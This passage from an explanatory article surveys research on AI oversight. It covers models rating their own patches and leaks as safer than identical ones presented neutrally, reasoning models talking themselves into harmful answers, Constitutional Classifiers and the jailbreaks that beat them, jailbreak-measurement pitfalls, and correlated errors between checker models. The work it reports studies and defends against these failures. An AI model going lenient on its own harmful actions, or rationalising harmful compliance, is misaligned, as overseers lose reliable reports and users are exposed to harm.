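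Singh and colleagues had to use openly available models because nobody outside Anthropic could run the original experiment on Claude. Their result weakens Lindsey's interpretation but doesn't prove that Claude would make the same mistake. A model's general sense that something is wrong might be somewhat useful for security, since many attacks arrive through the prompt. It would be less useful to an engineer who needs to know whether to inspect the prompt or the model.

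### The same patch in two places

A coding agent that reviews its own patch has less to work out than a model that must report its hidden activations, because the agent can read the patch. But Khullar and colleagues, who planted the malicious comments described at the start, suspected that the agent's verdict depends on where the patch appears in the conversation. They tested this by placing the same patch at different points.

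Khullar and colleagues tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, using three formats for rating a patch. In the neutral format, the user presents the patch in a new conversation and asks for a rating. In the second, the patch appears as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asks for a rating. In the third, the model writes the patch and rates it in a single reply. The paper defines self-attribution bias as the tendency to rate an action as safer or more correct in the second and third formats than in the neutral one.

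The experiment on code correctness used real software problems that a weaker model had failed to solve, and each project's tests determined which patches worked. GPT-5 rated its own patches with an AUROC of 0.99 in the neutral format, 0.92 when the patch appeared as its earlier reply, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in one reply. This means that, when a working patch was paired with a broken one, GPT-5 ranked them wrongly in about 1, 8 and 11 of every 100 pairs, respectively. Ratings rose more for broken patches than for working ones, so the bias was greatest for the patches a review most needs to catch.

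Khullar and colleagues used the planted comments to test security. They kept only the cases in which the model had followed the comment and written a vulnerable patch, so that they could measure bad reviewing separately from bad coding. The largest reported effect on approvals came in one setting, where models were five times as likely to approve such a patch when it appeared as their own work.

In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 could leak confidential documents by email. It sometimes rated the risk of a leak at 9 or 10 out of 10 in the neutral format, but at 0 when the same leak was presented as its own action. Shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common. Changing how long Claude Sonnet 4 could think had no consistent effect on the bias.

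In the neutral format, telling a model that it wrote the patch didn't usually produce the same leniency. Its average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other, whether the prompt named it as the author, named another model or didn't mention an author. Khullar and colleagues suggest that because developers train models to behave like coherent agents, a model may be inclined to stand by a patch it has just produced, but still treat a patch in the user's message as something to review, whoever the user says wrote it.

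The bias was much weaker, and often disappeared, when the researchers placed another model's patch in the earlier reply, so position does not fully explain it. The model may in some sense recognise its own work, although *Style, Not Self* found that models had little ability to do so when asked directly. Khullar and colleagues leave the mechanism for later research.

This makes the bias easy to miss in testing. A developer would normally test a monitor on a fixed set of patches, many of them written by people or other models, so that every candidate can be tested on the same labelled examples. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches as if they were its own, it scored 0.99 in both formats where GPT-5 had done worse on its own patches. A developer who saw only this result would think the formats were harmless. On a fixed set of essays, seven of the ten models were harsher when the essay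 was presented as their own work.

The error can lead a team to set the approval threshold too low. In a hypothetical example, broken patches score no higher than 4 out of 10 in the fixed test, so the team approves everything that scores 5 or more. If the monitor scores the agent's own broken patches two points higher, a patch that should have received a 4 gets a 6 and is approved. The solution is to test the monitor on actions that the model has just generated, in the same format that the product will use.

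The experiment uses tasks that are short and simple compared with an hours-long coding session, and it includes few cases in which a model did something extremely harmful without being steered towards it. The size of the effect in everyday use is therefore uncertain.

The result is also relevant to OpenAI's work on confessions, in which Joglekar and colleagues trained models to admit misbehaviour. Khullar and colleagues class confessions among the methods that implicitly treat the model as the author of what it is judging. Training for honesty might counteract the bias, but their experiment doesn't test this.

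### Preferring one's own work and missing one's own errors

Self-attribution bias concerns two ratings of the same text, whereas self-preference is a model's tendency to favour its own text over text by other models or people. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng use this definition of self-preference in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) and add that a model can prefer its own text without recognising it as its own. Self-preference is harder to interpret because the texts may differ in quality. A strong model might favour its own answers because they are better.

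Evidence on whether recent agents favour their own work is mixed. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate the chance that patches worked. GPT-5.2 Codex rated its own patches 23 percentage points more likely to work than patches from another model family, but Gemini 3 Pro rated GPT's patches 19 points more likely to work than its own. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) had three agents review the same 117 papers, all of which those agents had written. The strictest and most lenient reviewers differed by 2.8 points on average. Every agent's papers got their lowest scores from Codex and their highest from Kimi Code, so the reviewers' general strictness affected scores more than favouritism did.

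Models can also have a self-correction blind spot when nobody has asked them for a review. Tsui's *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) puts the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer, and checks whether the model corrects it. The blind spot rate, which measures how much less often a model corrects the error in its own answer, averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without extended reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4 had a rate of 41.4%.

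Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models could often correct the mistake when prompted to reconsider. Tsui links the problem to training data in which writers seldom catch their own errors. On one set of school mathematics problems, the models used nearly three times as many phrases that signal a correction when responding to errors from outside as when responding to their own. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) offers a mathematical account based on how errors spread from one step of an answer to the next.

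A reminder to reconsider is less likely to correct self-attribution bias, because the models in that experiment had already been explicitly asked to judge the patch. Extra reasoning made no consistent difference there either. But the two experiments used different models and tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### How far a fresh context goes

The simplest remedy for self-attribution bias is to copy the action and the relevant part of the transcript into a new conversation and ask for the rating there. For GPT-5's patches, this raises the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.99. It takes more computation than a follow-up question, which can reuse computation from the original conversation, but Khullar and colleagues consider the failures they found relatively easy to avoid this way.

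*Cross-Context Review* (2026) gives further reasons to separate writing from reviewing. A model's first answer can anchor its later judgements, and models often perform worse as a conversation gets longer. A working session may contain more than 50,000 tokens (words or fragments of words), while a reviewer who sees only the finished product may need to read 5,000 or fewer.

A fresh context can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. Kaddour and colleagues had three models attempt 100 difficult software tasks that required changes to about four files on average. A fresh copy of the same model then reviewed each patch. It could read the whole project but not run the code. In a second version, they told the model to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

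| Model | Patches that worked | Average estimate, ordinary review | AUROC, ordinary review | AUROC, told to find bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All three fresh reviewers were far too confident, and their ordinary reviews were barely better than guessing at telling good patches from bad ones, far below GPT-5's 0.99. The models and tasks differ, so the reason for the gap is uncertain, but the faults in these larger patches were probably harder to see. Self-attribution bias can't be the main cause, because the reviewers had no earlier answer to defend. Self-preference can't be either, because the models were also overconfident about patches from other model families.

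The models did slightly better when they estimated their chances before any patch existed, with AUROCs of 0.62 for GPT, 0.53 for Gemini and 0.64 for Claude. With only 100 tasks, these differences could be due to chance, but all three models improved. A plausible patch may distract a reviewer from what makes the task difficult. In one task, the software needed a new dark-mode setting for a web browser. Before seeing a patch, the model gave a 45% chance of success and correctly identified the main risk, which was not knowing the exact name of a setting. After reading a tidy-looking patch, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

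Telling the reviewer to find bugs sometimes exposed a fault that an ordinary review had missed. One patch, which failed, added a field to the list of data that a library catalogue retrieves. The ordinary review gave it an 85% chance of working. The bug-hunting review found that a later function would leave the field out of the response, and gave it a 25% chance. Across all the models, the share of failed patches given an estimate of 70% or more fell from 72% with ordinary review to 45% with bug-hunting review. The bug-hunting review cost about $0.52 per patch, compared with $0.23 for the ordinary one.

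For GPT, however, the bug-hunting instruction lowered the estimates by 11 percentage points for working patches and 12 for broken ones. It made the reviewer more cautious but no better at finding the broken patches. A simple statistical correction based on past results calibrated GPT's estimates much better than the new instruction did, but it leaves the patches ranked in the same order of risk. To improve that ranking, the reviewer needs new evidence, such as the results of running the code. OpenAI's code reviewer could run code, but these reviewers could not.

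## Tests of whether models can defend themselves against attack

The reviewers in those experiments were looking for accidental mistakes, but a model that reviews ordinary work well may still fail when someone tries to fool it. One early defence was to ask a model whether an answer it had just given was harmful.

### Rereading the answer

Phute, Helbling and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Self Defense*, tested a filter that checks a model's answer before the user sees it. Software inserts the answer into a fixed question about whether the text is harmful, then sends the question to another copy of the model. If the copy classifies the text as harmful, the software can block the answer. The copy needs no extra training. It doesn't receive the user's prompt, so a prompt that elicited a harmful answer can't directly affect its judgment.

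Researchers collected 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers from each of two models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B. When asked whether their own answers were harmful, both models caught 98% of the harmful ones. GPT-3.5 flagged none of the harmless answers, and Llama 2 flagged 9%. When the question came before the answer instead of after it, Llama 2 flagged 42% of the harmless answers, including one about opening a spreadsheet.

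Phute and colleagues concluded that the method cut attack success to "virtually 0", but their test was much easier than a real attack. They hand-picked explicitly harmful answers from Llama 2, which are easier to spot than borderline ones. They tried to reproduce a well-known automated attack but couldn't get it to work. They also didn't test attacks on the filter, since the harmful answers came from attempts to fool only the first copy of the model. An attacker who knew about the second copy would try to fool both.

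*Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs* (2024) tested self-evaluation on inputs that an attacker had altered. It still worked on these, while content-moderation services and the dedicated filter Llama Guard failed. But the paper acknowledges that attacks on self-evaluation exist and that people may find stronger ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that defences that look strong against fixed attacks do much worse against attackers who adapt to them. In two cases, attack success rates rose from as low as 1% to above 95%.

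### Recognising harm and helping anyway

In this kind of self-defence, software enforces the model's verdict on whether a request is harmful. Without that software, the model has to refuse on its own, and it may help with a request even after recognising that it is harmful.

Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, studied openly available models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Developers had trained these models further on subjects such as mathematics and code so that they would reason in writing before answering. The researchers gave both the original models and the reasoning versions 313 plainly harmful requests, without trying to trick them. The original models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time, but the reasoning versions did so 60% to 95% of the time.

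In roughly 20% to 60% of these failures, depending on the model, the written reasoning included at least one sentence justifying a response that the model's safety training was meant to prevent. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking. For example, when asked for a strategy to steal credit card details from a shop's customers, the model wrote that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, although the user had not said so.

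In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the model had also correctly reasoned that the request was harmful. The models answered correctly 95% to 99% of the time when the researchers asked them directly whether each request was safe or unsafe. Every request was harmful, so the test didn't measure false alarms, and a model that always said "unsafe" would have scored 100%. A developer who relied on this test would have thought the models nearly perfect, even though they helped with most of the requests.

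To find out why, Yong and Bach examined the activations of one 7-billion-parameter model. They identified one pattern associated with complying and another with judging a request harmful. Training on reasoning problems had made the model more compliant. As it wrote its justifications for complying, the harmfulness pattern weakened and the compliance pattern strengthened. Artificially restoring the harmfulness pattern could bring back the refusals.

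Adding just 50 examples of reasoning about safety to the training data produced a model that refused over 95% of harmful requests and still reasoned well. Large commercial models usually get far more safety training, so the failure rates in this experiment probably don't apply to them. The experiment is still a good reason to test what a model does as well as what it can recognise.

### Training a separate guard

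*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two classifiers that Anthropic trained separately from the model they protect. One reads the user's prompt, and the other reads the model's answer as it appears and can stop it partway through.

The training starts from a "constitution", which here means a list of harmful and harmless kinds of content. For example, explaining high-school chemistry is listed as harmless and acquiring restricted chemicals as harmful. A model without safety training writes many requests and answers of both kinds. The researchers translate and reword these, then add ordinary harmless requests and attacks that another model generated from descriptions of known techniques. If a new danger appears, they can change the list and generate new training data.

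The first prototype protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet with classifiers that were themselves retrained copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic invited 405 outsiders to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the harmful questions in a field. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. None of their 113 reports described an attack that got the model to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

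But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would have made it useless as a product. One tester seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but the researchers traced it to a bug in the surrounding system that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had correctly flagged an answer.

Anthropic then built a more practical version, using the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, to block information about chemical weapons. In an automated test with 10,000 attacks, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the amount of computation by 23.7%. No single technique in the test got answers to all ten questions. Sharma and colleagues took this as a sign that the classifiers also protected against universal jailbreaks.

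A public demonstration in February 2025 was a harder test. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get the system to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The system withstood these attempts for five days. By the end of the seventh day, four participants had gotten it to answer all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

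Anthropic points out that the demonstration made attacks easier than they would be in real use. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, which a criminal without expertise would struggle to judge. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in real use it could have responded to the attacks it saw. Even so, outsiders found within a week a kind of weakness that the developer's automated test had missed.

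### The second generation

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, kept testing the older design and found two more kinds of attack that could get past it. Both worked because one classifier checked only the request and the other checked only the answer. The researchers switched to an "exchange classifier", which checks the answer together with the request. This was safer but needed 50% more computation, so they tried using a lightweight classifier to screen everything and pass only suspicious exchanges to a better one.

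The final system replaces the lightweight classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to the protected model's internal activations. The probe adds very little computation because the model has already produced these activations. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system then combines the scores from the probe and the classifier.

The table compares the four designs. A vulnerability is serious if an attack can get the model to answer more than five of the eight test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

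| Design | Serious vulnerabilities found | Universal jailbreaks found by the paid testers | Share of ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (older design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap classifier, then a better one | 5 in 569,000 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
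| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 1 in 198,000 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The cost clearly fell, but testers found too few serious vulnerabilities to rank the designs with confidence. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, and testers would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. At the third design's rate, they would find one or none about half the time. Both percentages assume that each find is independent of the others. The zero counts also need some caution, because experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the third design, although they needed automated tools and a great deal of effort.

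On a collection of past jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores agreed less with the external classifier's than two external classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also worked better than combining two classifiers. The probe is perhaps the most interesting part for self-assessment, because it shows that a model's activations can contain useful evidence of an attack even if the model helps the attacker. Reading that evidence takes something other than the model's own answer. The theorem about weak filters that can't look inside the model doesn't apply to the probe, because the probe reads the activations.

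Outside testers at the UK's AI Security Institute had still found universal jailbreaks in every system they had tested, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). But some systems had become much harder to break. Experts needed 40 times as long to find a jailbreak for biological misuse in one model as in another released six months earlier. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, describes an increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours.

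Davies also compared models' general capability with their resistance to jailbreaks. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in resistance (R² = 0.097), and Davies attributes improvements in resistance to engineering effort instead. A developer therefore can't expect a model to become good at resisting jailbreaks just because it has become more capable.

### Why a success rate is hard to interpret

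Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. If each attempt independently has a probability *p* of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. When *p* is 1%, a tester who tries once has a 99% chance of seeing no harmful answer. Someone who tries 90 times has about a 60% chance of getting one, and someone who tries 300 times has about a 95% chance.

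In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2 7B. An automatic scorer, which checks how specific and convincing an answer is, found no harmful answers when the model answered each request once. When the model answered each request 100 times, the scorer found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. In an informal check by hand, the figure was about 42%.

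Luo and Gowda (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, also found that single answers understate vulnerability, but they suggest that about three answers per prompt reveal most of it. That may be true of the small models they tested, some of which failed often, but three answers are too few to detect rare failures reliably. They would catch a failure that occurs in 1% of answers only about 3% of the time, so an auditor of a well-protected model would need many more.

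Someone also has to decide which answers count as harmful, and there are usually too many for people to read. The simplest automated scorers search for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and count every answer without one as a successful attack. In tests on three models, Nguyen and colleagues found that one attack had a success rate of 96.0% when scored by a phrase search, 62.7% by a trained classifier and 2.7% by a language model with detailed instructions. Of the 50 answers they examined from one model, 31 only reworded the request.

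More careful scorers also disagree. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six of them on two sets of answers that people had labelled. The best, JADES, splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer on each. It agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time on the first set and 95.2% on the second. The second result is more convincing because the JADES team also built the first set. JailbreakBench's scorer, which gives a single overall verdict, agreed with the human labels 85.5% of the time on the second set, but only 64.7% of the answers it counted as successful attacks were successful according to those labels.

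Anthropic had trouble with its scorers too. In the first bounty programme, the best reports mostly exploited the scoring rules rather than getting past the classifiers. During the public demonstration, the automatic grader, a version of Claude, refused to grade about 1% of submissions. Anthropic later calculated that rerunning the grader would have changed 0.26% of the results, so the refusals probably made little difference.

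These choices make it risky to compare success rates from different papers. On one model, Nguyen and colleagues found that attack A beat attack B by 64% to 32%. When they changed the number of answers and separate searches each attack was allowed, B beat A by 66% to 16%. They tested only three small models and didn't repeat the whole experiment, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

Even figures from the same paper can be misleading. Sharma and colleagues report that 86% of attacks succeeded against an unguarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the automated test, but only about 14% succeeded in a sample of prompts from the bounty programme. The model versions differed slightly, but the prompts probably mattered more. To get past the classifiers, the bounty hunters had changed their questions so much that even an unguarded model often gave no useful harmful information.

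The same goes for false refusals. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop. But Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic, and the drop from 0.073% to 0.05% is about a third.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) separates two problems that people often confuse when making such comparisons. Two success rates may measure the same thing, but one of them inaccurately, or they may measure different things. A better scorer helps only with the first problem. To solve the second, testers would have to agree on what counts as a success and how many attempts to allow. Developers and outside auditors face both problems.

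### Predicting vulnerability from other models

A full test can take thousands of prompts, and a developer may need to repeat it whenever the model or its instructions change. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) describes a way to assess a new model with a small number of prompts. The researchers had results for 82 models from 24 providers, and they compare the new model's answers with those models' answers to the same prompts. If the new model answers much like models that are easy to jailbreak, they predict that it will be easy to jailbreak too.

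They tested how well this identifies the most vulnerable quarter of models, using AUPRC, a measure on which random guessing scores about 0.25 and a perfect ranking scores 1. With 50 prompts instead of the full 2,622, it scored 0.94. That score combined two estimates, one from the comparison with other models and one from the new model's own success rate on the 50 prompts, with the success rate getting 84% of the weight on average. The comparison matters more when there are very few prompts. With only five, it scored 0.67 by itself, while the success rate scored 0.59.

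Harmless prompts worked about as well for these comparisons as most kinds of harmful ones. An outsider could therefore roughly estimate a model's vulnerability without asking it for anything dangerous or relying on its knowledge of itself. This fits Blandfort and Pawar's finding that other models' measured behaviour predicted a model's tendencies better than the model's own account did.

The method predicts an average, so it won't find a particular vulnerability or show how to fix it. It also needs many results from models that have already been tested. A model's name alone may be a poor guide to its risk. When Helm and colleagues gave one small model 100 different sets of standing instructions, the share of attacks that succeeded ranged from 22% to 80%.

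### Using AI to search for weaknesses

In automated red-teaming, an AI system generates attacks and tries them on a model, often using the results to decide what to try next. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) argues that manual testing is slow, expensive and inconsistent, and that it misses some kinds of attack. An automated system can run continuously and repeat the same tests after every change.

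The experts who broke the third of Anthropic's designs used automated tools and succeeded where the paid testers hadn't. It's hard to say how much of their success was due to the tools. *AutoAdvExBench*, a 2025 benchmark, gave AI agents less human help and tested whether they could break published defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a classifier. Together, the strongest agents broke 87% of the defences written as exercises but only 37% of those from real research code.

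Success on the exercises was a poor guide to success on the real code. Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real defences, and Claude Opus 4 broke 79% and 30%. AI agents have improved a lot since then, so these percentages probably understate what they can do now. The benchmark also didn't test chatbots. Still, the results are a reason not to judge an automated tester by how well it does on practice problems.

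*Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of 15 red-teamers, reports that 11 of them had high hopes for automation but didn't rely on the available tools. One said that some content "cannot be accurately judged by automated tools" and still needed a person to review it. Part of the problem may therefore be recognising a harmful answer rather than producing one.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* holds that manual testing is still critical for finding new kinds of attack. Anthropic's experience gives this some support. Its automated red-teaming started from descriptions of known techniques, and later testing found attacks that still worked against the classifiers trained on the results.

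Automated tests can also miss harm that depends on how people use a product. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) criticises current practice for focusing on the model and neglecting the application around it and its effects on society. Human teams often neglect these too. The red-teamers in *Organization Matters* rarely used research on real users to decide what to test, and often started work just before a product was released.

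*Who Does What in AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that AI do some auditing tasks alone, help people with others and leave the rest to them, because automation covers more ground but lacks the understanding of context needed to identify real harms. Auditors also have to decide whether the AI that searches for attacks may judge the results. In the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, the same model helped construct some of the attacks and then scored them. The researchers recommend using a separate scorer where possible.

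## How often different models make the same mistakes

Using a second model to check the first removes the bias that comes from a model judging its own output. But the second model helps only when it catches an error that the first one missed. If both miss the same security hole, they agree that the code is safe, and nobody has a reason to look again. The models' errors are correlated if both models are wrong on the same cases more often than they would be by chance.

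### Programs written separately that failed together

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and the system runs every version and uses the majority answer. If two programs fail independently, each once in 10,000 runs, they fail together only once in 100 million. Airbus applied the idea with two programs in the A310's wing controls, which disconnected if the programs disagreed.

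Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. At two universities, 27 students each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time.

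But on 1,255 of the tests, two or more programs failed together. The paper's test statistic implies that this would have happened on about 126 tests if the programs had failed independently. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, and these shared faults turned up at both universities. For example, the programs had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. One way is to measure the angle at one of the points, which must be either 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. One program with this fault failed 231 times because of it. Another failed 37 times, each time on a test that the first program also failed.

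Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and its authors defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The study's fairly modest conclusion was that several versions may still be safer than one, but by less than the assumption of independence predicts.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They used 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the first 200 tests. In the million-test run, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected. In 87 of 158 pairs of faulty programs from different agents, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs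 calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

Taking a majority vote among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. More than half of the 387 came from a single program that failed 10,469 times, which two better programs could outvote. The published totals imply that the groups that still failed did so on about 416 tests on average, and none failed on more than 419. This narrow range suggests that nearly all of the remaining failures came from one fault shared by at least two of the three programs.

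A larger study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), found a similar pattern on 224 programming problems. A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. The figure was below 30% when all the programs came from the same model, so mixing models helped, but the failures were still far from independent.

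### Calculating how often two checkers both miss

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) defines false agreement as two checkers both accepting the same false claim, such as "this patch is safe" when the patch is dangerous. The rate of false agreement depends on how often each checker errs and how strongly their errors are correlated.

To derive it, consider only false claims. Let *E*₁ be 1 if the first checker accepts a claim and 0 if it rejects it, and define *E*₂ in the same way for the second checker. The averages of *E*₁ and *E*₂ are the error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂. The product *E*₁*E*₂ is 1 only when both checkers accept the claim, so its average is the false-agreement rate, FA. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, which here is FA − *p*₁*p*₂. Their correlation, ρ, is the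 covariance divided by both standard deviations, and the standard deviation of a quantity that is 1 with probability *p* and otherwise 0 is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). Rearranging gives:

FA = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ · √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) · √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation.

Suppose one checker wrongly accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.5%, of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, we add that correlation times the standard deviations of the two checkers' errors (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.218). This adds about 2 percentage points, for a total of about 2.5%. The total can't exceed 5%, because the better checker accepts only 5% of false claims. The table shows these rates applied to 1,000 false claims, of which the better checker accepts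 50.

| Correlation of errors | False claims that both accept | The better checker's 50 errors that the other one catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 45 |
| 0.3 | about 25 | about 25 |
| 0.69, the highest possible at these error rates | 50 | 0 |

The two checkers' error rates are the same in every row, so an auditor who knows only those rates can't tell whether the second checker catches nearly all of the first one's mistakes or none of them.

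Choosing the most different checker can also increase false agreement. Suppose the team replaces the checker that errs 10% of the time with one that errs 20% of the time, but whose errors have a correlation of only 0.2 with those of the better checker, which the team keeps. False agreement rises slightly, from about 2.5% to 2.7%.

### More capable models make more similar mistakes

Two accurate models often agree because both are usually right. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) therefore measured how much more often models agree than independent models of the same accuracy would. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, and a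 preliminary analysis suggested that a different model architecture might not be enough to reverse it.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models and measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one leaderboard the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random guessing among the wrong options. On another, where most questions had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers, but accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

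These percentages are not values of ρ. A multiple-choice question has several wrong answers, so two models can both be wrong and still disagree, which alerts anyone comparing them. Two checkers that label a patch either safe or unsafe always agree when both are wrong, so the relevant measure is how often both err on the same patch.

Similarity also distorts the scores models give each other. Kim and colleagues used one model as the judge, treating its answers as the answer key for the others. Wrong answers counted as correct whenever the judge had made the same mistake, so models weaker than the judge scored too high. Stronger models scored too low because they lost points for answering correctly where the judge was wrong.

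Goel and colleagues had nine models judge written answers from 39 others without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B judged the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B right 67% of the time. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, scored against known answers, the small Qwen model got 41% right and the Llama model 51%. All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. Models' preference for their own answers therefore seems to extend to similar models from other companies. The study can't establish that similarity causes the higher scores, because the researchers had no way to make a model less similar without also making it less capable.

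### Two models judging the same claims

The 2025 studies counted shared mistakes but didn't separate the effect of accuracy from that of correlation. Gorbett and colleagues separated the two, using 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download, from five families and with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. The five datasets included simple factual statements, questions about a passage and film reviews. The researchers obtained each model's verdict on a claim both from the probability of answering "Yes" when asked whether the claim was true and from a probe trained to predict from the model's activations whether a claim is true.

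When the researchers used models' answers to judge claims, pairs of models both accepted 13.3% of false claims. With one type of probe, set to accept the same share of claims overall, the figure was 9.1%. Most of the drop came from the chance term in the formula, which fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the correlation term fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%. The probes were more accurate than the answers, but their errors were no more independent. When two probes were applied to the same claims, they disagreed on only about two fifths of the better probe's mistakes.

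The study also tested the common advice to choose a checker from a different model family. With the first type of probe, this reduced the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type, correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. This was partly because two families had only one model each, and those models were less accurate than average. Leaving them out removed the rise, but choosing a different family still reduced false agreement by at most about one percentage point. False agreement varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer would learn much more by testing a particular pair than by checking which companies made the models.

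Such a test normally requires someone to know which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues measure part of the problem without that knowledge. They pair each claim with its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72, and ask each model about the two claims separately. Exactly one is true, so a model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. If two models both accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is false.

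For example, suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of the 10, both also accept the true claim. Someone without the answers can count those 6 and conclude that the false-agreement rate is at least 6%. In the other 4, at least one model accepts only the false claim, so an observer can't tell whether the models agree on the false claim or the true one.

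How much the method misses depends on how the models err. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say "Yes", the method detected 30% to 78% of false agreements in their answers, depending on the dataset. For probes, the range was 5% to 77%. Training a checker to answer consistently removes contradictions without necessarily making it right, so the method may find the fewest errors in the checkers that developers would most want to use. For example, an auditor could ask two code reviewers whether a patch is safe and, separately, whether it contains a vulnerability. The method would detect an error if both answered yes to both questions, but not if both said that a dangerous patch was safe and had no vulnerability.

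The researchers also trained a detector to pick out the false claims among those that both probes accepted. Its AUROC was 0.82 on the kind of data used to train it but about 0.65 on new datasets. Using both models' activations gave no advantage over using the better one's alone, and a probe trained to recognise true claims outperformed the detector.

### Panels of judges

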